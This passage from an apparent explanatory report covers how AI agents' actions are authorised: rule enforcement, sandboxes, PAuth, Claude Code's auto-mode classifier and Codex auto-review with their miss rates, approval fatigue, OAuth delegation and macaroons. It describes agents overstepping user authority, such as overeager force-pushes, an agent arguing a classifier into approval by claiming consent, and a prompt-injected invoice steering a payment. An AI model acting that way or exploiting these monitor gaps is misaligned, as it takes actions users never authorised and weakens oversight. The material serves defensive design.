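PCAS enforces only the rules that someone has written for it. Both companies' policies also require agents to make one tool call at a time, but the researchers wrote no rule for this, and agents broke the requirement in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, with or without the monitor. The airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a booking changes, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, about any reservation. The call could therefore pass if the model wrongly treated a "yes" about one flight as consent to change another.

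### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that an agent's software can reach. It is most useful when an agent writes and runs its own code, because a check on named tools may not detect what that code does. If the agent misreads a request to tidy a folder and deletes everything it can find, only what is inside the sandbox is lost.

Surapani and colleagues rate sandboxing as complete for effects on the host computer. It can stop a command that would wipe a disk, but it can't determine whether the user authorised an email. If an agent has to send email, the sandbox must let email out, and an unauthorised message can leave the same way as an authorised one.

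Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey narrow this gap. One, ceLLMate, intercepts a browser agent's web requests and links actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. Another, ZTAC, establishes which object a name refers to before it authorises access. It checks again at the moment of use, since an approved file name might by then point to a different file.

### Permissions at the outside service

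The outside service can refuse a request regardless of how the agent produced it, even if an attacker controls the harness. But Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which controls closer to the resource have more power to enforce a limit but less information about the task than controls closer to the model. The large cloud companies' permission systems fit this pattern, since they can restrict an agent to certain services or categories of tool but not to a particular user's task.

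A service can enforce a more exact boundary if someone specifies what is permitted. In the test set-up of *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers list the actions and resources permitted for each task, and the service checks every request against the list before acting. The model can't add to the list, but someone has to prepare one for every task.

### PAuth: deriving the permitted calls from the task

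PAuth, the system by Sharma and colleagues that can authorise a payment of a quarter of a bank balance, removes most of that preparation. The full process has four steps.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and software sends it to every service involved.
2. Each service's own model translates the text into a short program. It receives no emails or web pages, so hostile instructions in them can't reach it.
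3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the calls that this service should receive, with their arguments and conditions.
4. Each service signs the results it returns. The agent passes them on to the next service, which recalculates the expected values and compares them with the call.

For example, a user might ask an agent to buy the cheapest item in a shop if it costs less than $80. The task does not state the amount to pay, so the bank requires signed results from the shop showing that the item was within budget, that the agent added it to the cart and that the cart's total equals the payment. If the agent misread the budget and chose a more expensive item, the payment would fail this check. The bank would then ask the user, who could still approve the payment.

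The test set has 95 tasks adapted from AgentDojo and five new shopping tasks. The 634 calls that PAuth blocked changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task did not need, or skipped a condition. Of the 100 tasks, 44 take at least three calls, so a user who had to approve each call would get many more approval requests than with PAuth.

The perfect score on bad calls is not very surprising, because the researchers constructed those calls to differ from the task, and software that compares values exactly will catch any difference once it has the right expected call. The result mainly shows that the services' models translated these tasks correctly, which two of the researchers confirmed by hand.

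Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors would nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong call would get through only if it happened to match a wrong rule. This is convincing for random errors, but less so for errors that the agent and the service share. If both run similar models and misread an unclear sentence in the same way, the service's rule will match the agent's wrong call. PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user has carefully reviewed its wording.

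Each service must also receive the full text of the task, so the bank learns what the user wants from the shop. A proxy can do the checking for a service that has not adopted PAuth, but the protection then depends on the proxy.

### Limits lost between layers

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several of these controls, but Zhou and Zhang warn that a limit can be lost between one control and the next. Suppose a written policy lets an agent send only the summary, and only to Alice, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential and delivers to Bob, even though every component has applied its own rules correctly.

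They express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives the effects those controls allow, and α translates those effects into the policy's terms. Every translated effect must be in ⟦P⟧, the set of effects the policy permits. The controls allow sending to Bob, which is outside ⟦P⟧, so they violate this condition.

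Software can check this condition only if the policy and each tool's effects have suitable formal descriptions and no action can bypass the controls. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list what a tool may read, send and change. Keeping these contracts accurate is an open problem, particularly for outside services whose code the deployer can't inspect.

Tests may also miss the problem, because an agent can complete a task properly while holding a credential that would have let it do far more. Zhou and Zhang therefore want benchmarks to cover both what the agent did and what unauthorised effects remain possible.

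### What enforcement costs

Configuration takes skilled work. The airline and retail policies in the PCAS test are each hundreds of lines of ordinary language, and their formal versions each contain several dozen rules. A language model can draft the rules, but it may leave out or distort a condition, so someone must check the draft against the original policy.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, always using a prompt that repeated the user's task after every batch of tool results.

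| Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| With rules on where a call's arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |
| With a ban on consequential calls after any untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |

The ban prevents the agent from completing so many tasks because a single outside email makes everything that follows suspect. The rules on arguments are more lenient, since they allow some calls whose details come from the user or from trusted records. They stop nearly as many attacks, but the agent still loses about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise complete. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but it probably isn't for one that drafts internal notes.

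Better planning could recover some of the lost work. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can analyse records on the user's own system or send them to a hosted service. If both methods give an adequate report, the agent should choose the one its existing permissions cover. It should ask for more access only when no adequate method falls within those permissions.

The checks are fast. In the customer service tests, the median PCAS check took under a millisecond, and Fatmi reports 2.24 milliseconds on a single computer. Refusals take longer because the model has to read the reason and try again. In the merger test, the average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy. In customer service, where refusals were rarer, the median time rose by less than 7%. PAuth's main cost is the initial translation, which averaged between 0.2 and 3.8 cents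 per task, depending on the model. Every service involved has to pay it.

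## Approval by users and by classifiers

When no fixed rule settles a call, a policy check can send it to an approval gate, where the action waits until a person or another model allows it. A decision scope depends on such gates for everything the agent must ask about. But a "yes" at the gate grants authority only if the approver:

- sees the action that will run
- understands its effect
- is entitled to allow it
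- decides before it happens.

Suppose a coding agent is about to force-push, which overwrites a software project's shared history and can erase colleagues' work. A developer who approves a request to "update the repository" has not seen the action. Another developer may approve the exact command without knowing what a force-push does. A contractor may understand the command but have no right to overwrite the main branch. Someone who finds the push in a log the next morning can accept the result, but it is too late to approve the push.

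Software can hold an action until a person approves it and can show that person the exact command, but it cannot confirm that they understood it. An organisation can also block some actions outright, so that users without the authority to allow them cannot approve them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful test of these conditions because Anthropic has published much of its design and several evaluations. In August 2026 the company also changed the default on many plans from user approval to approval by a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action.

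### Claude Code's permission modes

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six settings for how much the agent may do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project folder and read-only commands | The user decides on each one. |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides on each one. |
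| Plan | Research for a proposed plan | Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan. |
| Auto | Reads and most file edits in the project folder | A classifier decides on most of them. |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode or the user's own rules allow | Claude Code refuses them. |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few still need an answer, such as deleting the home directory. |

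Users and organisations can add rules on top of a mode. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and an ask rule prompts the user even in auto mode.

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set a different default. By late November, auto mode was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law. Automated runs also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code rejects any call in them that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

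### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many prompts that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

The 97% figure doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another method, which has nothing to do with safety.

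A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

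Testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline is strong evidence of fatigue, but the 13.6% may be too low for developers doing their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

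Another problem with prompts is that people who tire of them find ways to switch them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Such a rule can be a valid grant if the user understands what it covers. But a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" covers almost any program the agent might write, so the user approves those programs without seeing them.

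### How users supervise agents

Before the default changed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

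Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though Anthropic concedes that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption is a form of oversight, but it does not meet the conditions for approval. It usually comes after the agent has started, and the lack of one does not show that the user saw or understood what the agent did. This matters much more for an email that has been sent than for a file edit that the user can undo.

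The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's programming interface. Claude classified each call from its context:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

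Even 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in this sample. Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls when the work was harder to follow, with 67% on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But customers may have reviews that aren't visible in the data, which would raise the true figure. "Involved in some way" is also a much weaker standard than approval, since a person may have written the original request and never seen the call.

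### What the classifier receives and blocks

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's and organisation's rules. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach.

In requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons. An agent could use its explanations to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Tool results could expose the classifier to hostile text from a web page or file.

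The classifier's input omits the agent's explanations and tool results, so it can lack the source of a detail in a tool call. If the agent cancels a computing job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the input doesn't show whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. Anthropic tested other inputs on its set of real overeager actions, in which Claude had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier less accurate. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

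By default, the classifier blocks actions such as:

- sending sensitive data outside the trusted environment
- deploying software to production
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- granting access permissions
- force-pushing
- merging code that no person has approved.

The user can clear many of these blocks with a specific message. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. A user can also forbid something in conversation, such as pushing code before a review, and the agent's judgement that the review is complete doesn't lift the ban. However, the ban can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

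A few "hard deny" rules, including the one against sending data out, apply whatever the user writes. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The soft rules don't determine who may approve an action. In auto mode, a developer's own exception can override a soft rule that the organisation has added. An organisation that wants to reserve a decision for itself therefore has to use a deny rule in its centrally managed settings.

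### When control returns to the user

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about each action again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an automated run with no user to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with other work.

If the classifier fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Claude Code also shows a special prompt for commands it recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal refuses the command if nobody responds to this prompt within two minutes. In both cases, Claude Code treats the lack of a decision as a refusal.

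### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier, which works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about anything the filter flags.

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
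| 52 real overeager actions: misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The classifier's 11% miss rate in the August experiment does not show that it had improved since March. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to catch than overeager actions, which often resemble reasonable work.

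Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap.

To test the classifier, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, partly by giving it more information about the code repository. The firm Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The classifier accounts for little of that result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude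 models in bypass mode, which doesn't use the classifier.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He would rather not give the agent access to harmful tools or sensitive data.

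### Codex's approval settings

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can reach and who approves exceptions. By default, it can read files, edit within its workspace and run routine commands inside a sandbox. Other settings make it read-only or remove the sandbox. Under the default approval policy, "on-request", Codex asks before it goes beyond the sandbox, while under "never" it doesn't ask. OpenAI has retired a third policy, "untrusted", which asked before any command outside a trusted set. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, dates its removal to version 0.149.0.

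Users can have a second Codex agent answer these requests in their place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox and its limits stay the same.

| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the check | Most actions other than reads and edits in the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls whose settings require approval |
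| What the checking model receives | User messages, project instructions and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results; it can also look things up |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How the user can override a refusal | Names the exact action in a message, or approves it from a list | Approves one retry from a list, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse |

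*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

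A 99% approval rate would suggest fatigue in a person, but in a model it may mean only that most requests were harmless. Only tests with known dangerous actions can distinguish lax review from harmless requests. On OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data out. Trębacz and colleagues still found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and they don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

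### Authorisation or risk estimate

It is debatable whether a classifier's pass authorises an action or only estimates its risk. A manager can tell an assistant to approve routine orders, and those orders are authorised even though the manager never sees them. A user who selects auto mode arguably delegates approval to the classifier in the same way. The classifier also meets some of the conditions for approval better than a tired person does, because it checks each action it receives before the action runs, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Anthropic instructs it to check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal.

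However, the assistant has a role in the firm and answers for mistakes, while the classifier has no responsibility and no rights of its own to pass on. The comparison is even weaker now that auto mode is the default, because many users never chose it. They get a notice the first time, but that is weak evidence that they meant to hand over their approvals.

The classifier's errors also suggest that it is better at identifying dangerous actions than at judging whether the user has authorised them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the dangerous step but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push.

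Users often don't say in their request whether an action is permitted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. A reference answer for each task defined what the agent was permitted to change. The agents' permission checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in Codex. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that weren't stated in the request or in any tool result. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without saying that colleagues' files should be kept.

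Calling these approvals errors is a little harsh, because the checkers had not been given the rule, but they show that a checker's approval can't replace a decision the user never expressed. Switching to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't help either. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model returned no verdict on any case that reached the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In a separate set of 224 actions, the number of authorised actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134.

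Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
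| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences stating the scope came from the reference answers, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be. The tasks were also designed to be ambiguous. Even so, the improvement was large and came from information about authority rather than from a better model.

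Once the scope was stated, tool results also helped. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, with the job's owner named in an earlier result. When several models were tested with the same procedure, adding the results cut misses on these cancellations from 60% to 4%. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier, which protects against hostile text but makes ownership harder to check.

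Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, so its decisions show which rating prevails. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a comment that the action was small or reversible. A low authorisation rating means that the user probably hadn't authorised the action, so these 16 approvals were plainly based on estimated risk.

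Some questions of authority require facts from outside the conversation. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in business systems, pairs versions of the same task in which the agent's authority differs. In 140 of its 142 tasks, both versions start with identical text, so a classifier that reads only this text can do no better than guess. To do better, it would have to look up the current records.

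People also find it hard to judge whether an agent had authority for an action. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged this for 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings. The volunteers were outsiders, however. Unlike an outsider or a classifier, a principal who gets a clear question can settle the matter by deciding.

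A classifier's pass carries authority when it applies a rule or instruction from someone entitled to give it. If a user writes "force-push this branch" and the classifier allows the push, the user authorised it. If the user wrote only "clean this up", the pass means that the classifier found too little reason to block the push. A record that listed both pushes as "approved" would not show which one the user had authorised.

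Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to critical production systems. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. At Garner Health, a manager has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

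## How authority is delegated, passed on and withdrawn

After a payment passes an approval gate, the bank still has to establish who is requesting it. The invoice agent can impersonate the finance manager by using the manager's own login or token, in which case the bank can identify only the manager. With delegation, the agent uses a credential that identifies both the manager and the agent.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
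|---|---|---|
| What the bank's log can show | The finance manager made a payment. | The invoice agent made a payment for the finance manager. |
| Rules the bank can apply | Those for the manager | Tighter ones for the agent |
| How the bank can stop the agent | By locking out the manager too | By blocking the agent alone |

Services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. This impersonation is hardest to avoid when an agent operates a website through a browser, because it clicks the same buttons as the user and bypasses the controls on programming interfaces. Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the agent's platform would sign its web requests. The signature would identify the platform to the website, but it wouldn't show what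 the user had allowed.

### Token exchange

OAuth has had a standard way to issue delegated tokens since 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a request in which a client trades one token for another. The subject token represents the party the work is for, and the actor token represents the party doing it. The invoice agent could get its token as follows:

1. The finance manager logs in at the bank's authorisation server and receives a token.
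2. The agent's harness sends the server that token as the subject token and the agent's own token as the actor token, with the scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this manager. The manager's token can name the agent in a field called "may_act".
4. The server issues a new token, which the harness presents to the bank's payment service.

In simplified form, the new token might contain:

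```
{
  "iss": "bank-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "payment", "max_amount": "5000 EUR" }
  ],
  "exp": "18:00 today"
}
```

The first two fields give the issuer and the audience, which is the service that should accept the token. "Sub" is the subject, "act" the actor and "exp" the expiry time. A real token would express the time as a number and carry the issuer's signature.

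Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token, which the standard also allows. In an online illustration called *Token exchange impersonation*, Charlie obtains a token for Bob. The authorisation server checks that Charlie is allowed to do this, but the new token is indistinguishable from one that Bob obtained himself. Only the authorisation server's log could connect Charlie with later actions. A delegation token gives no better record if the bank logs "sub" but not "act".

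### Three credentials for one delegation

Earlier in 2025, South and colleagues had proposed dividing this information between three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the ordinary proof of login in OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can hold a unique identifier, the agent's capabilities and limitations, and its links to other systems.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user. It refers to the other two tokens and sets the conditions, such as a scope and an expiry time. It can also summarise the task's goal and give an address for logs.

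The user registers the agent with an OpenID provider, where outside services can verify the tokens. In the earlier example, a physician's agent could not process video. An agent-ID token would have given the portal this information, and the portal could have requested a human review.

In token exchange the authorisation server signs the new token, whereas here the user signs the delegation token. The user's signature is better evidence that the user made the grant, since the server could not have produced it. But someone else could have used the user's key, and a user who did sign may not have read the terms.

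South and colleagues recommend basing an agent's limits on resources, such as folders and databases, because software can list and check these more reliably than tasks. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. A language model turns the instruction into formal rules, and the user reviews them.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a service can check without a central login provider. These credentials let a user disclose only the details a service needs, but they lack OAuth's well-tested methods for renewal and revocation. The whole scheme is a proposed design that South and colleagues did not test on working services.

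### What current products support

The OpenID Foundation paper recommends building on existing standards where possible. Its main proposals have had mixed success since October 2025.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use OAuth to authenticate agents | The Model Context Protocol supports this, but authorisation is still optional. |
| Replace anonymous client registration | The protocol now prefers a published description of each client. It has deprecated open registration but still permits it. |
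| Manage agents' access through the company's login system | A stable extension to the protocol does this, and several large products support it. |
| Name the user and agent separately in tokens | Token exchange can do this, but the protocol's core authorisation rules don't list it among the standards they build on. |
| Notify services promptly when access ends | The OpenID Foundation has a standard for this, Shared Signals, which is not on the protocol's list either. |

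The Model Context Protocol is stricter about where a client can use a token. The client must name the intended server when it requests one, and a server must not pass on a token meant for another service. These rules prevent one service from reusing a token at another. A server that turns an agent's tool calls into requests to a bank therefore needs a separate credential for the bank. However, South found in 2025 that the protocol did not fully standardise how servers get this second credential, and that many used their own arrangements. The names of the user and agent can be lost at that point.

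The extension for companies is called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. When an employee logs in, the agent's software gets a signed grant from the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The software then exchanges the grant for an access token at each connected service, without showing the employee a consent screen. Administrators set access by group and role. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, and Claude, Visual Studio Code, Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others as early adopters. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Agentic AI Foundation) describes a version for Keycloak, an open-source login system.

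Authorising agents through a firm's policy reduces approval fatigue and gives administrators a single audit trail of access decisions. This suits a firm that is the principal, because its policy is the source of the agent's authority. But the audit trail records which services an employee's software could reach, and does not show whether the employee asked for a particular action there.

Support is uneven elsewhere. In August 2026 Microsoft released a hosted server that gives agents access to software projects in Azure DevOps. According to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't connect because Microsoft's login system, Entra, supported neither open registration nor the published descriptions that replace it. MCP originally had no authentication. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that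 older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

Even a well-identified client may be an application, such as Claude Desktop, in which a user can run many agents. South therefore considers a client ID insufficient to identify an agent. Microsoft and Okta have products that give each agent its own identity, but in 2025 the products worked together only to a limited extent.

### From user to agent to sub-agent

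Suppose the invoice agent gives the job of making payments to a sub-agent. After another token exchange, the bank might receive a token with these fields:

```
"sub": "finance-manager",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outer "act" names the current actor, and the inner one names an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as history only, so the bank must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. It therefore has no standard way to refuse a payment on the grounds that an untrusted agent was involved earlier.

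Services may also treat the delegation history differently. In the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that the token exchange standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain. For example, an agent that exchanges the same token twice may appear in the chain twice. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see. In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds similar inconsistencies between token types.

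Authority should shrink along such a chain. If S₀ is what the finance manager allowed and S₁, S₂ and so on are the scopes at each later step, attenuation requires

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

Each scope may be the same as the one before it or narrower. For example, the invoice agent, which can read invoices and make payments, could give one sub-agent only the right to read invoices and another only the right to pay the suppliers in today's batch.

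An agent can narrow a token in two main ways. With token exchange, it asks the authorisation server for a weaker token. This keeps policy in one place and makes revocation easier, but each handover requires a request to the server. The other way is to use macaroons or biscuits, which are tokens that let the holder add a restriction without contacting anyone.

A macaroon does this with a keyed hash function H, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The bank holds a secret key k and computes a signature for the token's identifier. Each restriction c then produces a new signature from the previous one:

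s₀ = H(k, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

The bank gives the invoice agent a signature and the restriction "payments up to 5,000 euros". The agent adds the restriction "only to Supplier A" and passes both restrictions to a sub-agent with a new signature. The sub-agent can't remove the supplier restriction, because that would require the first signature, which it never received. The bank uses its key to recompute the signatures, then checks that the payment meets both restrictions.

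Attenuation works well for actions and resources but not for budgets. The invoice agent may spend 40,000 euros in one run. If it gives each of two sub-agents a token with a limit of 40,000 euros, neither token exceeds the agent's own authority, but together they allow 80,000 euros of spending. The agent has to divide the budget between the sub-agents, or the bank has to keep one running total for the whole chain.

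### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that exploits a proxy in this way. The proxy is a server that connects many clients to an outside service under one client ID.

1. The user connects to the outside service through the proxy and consents. A cookie in the user's browser records this.
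2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new login.
3. The outside service's authorisation server recognises the cookie and the proxy's ID, and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker's client, which can trade it for access.

The user consented to the proxy but not to the attacker's client. The proxy can prevent the attack by asking the user to approve each new client before contacting the outside service. The protocol's move away from open registration also helps, although some proxies remain exposed.

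An agent can become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority, even when the login process works correctly. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to pay another account. A sub-agent that can only read invoices includes them in its summary, and the invoice agent makes the payment. The bank receives a valid token with the correct names and a permitted amount. Delegation helps the firm trace the payment, but only a limit on recipients, or another check on the call itself, would stop it.

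### Permitted data and forbidden results

Checking each access request separately can also miss what an agent learns by combining permitted data. Suppose a firm lets managers see each department's total payroll and the staff directory, but not individual salaries. A department's annual payroll rises from 250,000 to 310,000 euros in a month when one person joins and nobody leaves. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new employee earns 60,000 euros a year.

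An agent could use valid permissions to retrieve both payroll totals and the directory, then report a salary that the manager is not allowed to see. Dividing the work between agents would not prevent this. One sub-agent might have access only to the payroll totals and another only to the directory, which would comply with attenuation, but the main agent would still combine their answers.

South describes a related problem with shared agents. A chief financial officer (CFO) has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the CFO can, and it may disclose them to everyone in the channel. OAuth assumes that a client acts for one person, and South found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a group.

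A cautious rule would let a person see an answer only if they may read every source behind it. With R for the set of permitted readers, an answer based on sources a and b would have

R(answer) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

This protects the salaries in the CFO's channel but also withholds many harmless answers. It doesn't help in the payroll case, because the manager is allowed to read all the sources. There, the firm would need a rule about the result itself, such as a ban on comparing totals for groups that differ by one person.

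The firm's policy was already weak, since the manager could have done the same subtraction without an agent. But few managers would search hundreds of sources for such combinations, whereas an agent might do so while handling an ordinary request.

### Delegation as a graph

A token records the authority that existed when the server issued it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) instead store delegations as links in a graph, which software checks at every request. Their model covers full delegation and delegation limited by scope, conditions, time or number of handovers. It also allows delegations that need several people's approval.

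An agent a may perform action r on resource o only if

a ∈ InScope(o) ∩ Chain(r, o)

InScope(o) is the set of agents with an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource. Chain(r, o) is the set of agents linked by a series of valid delegations to a human who may perform the action.

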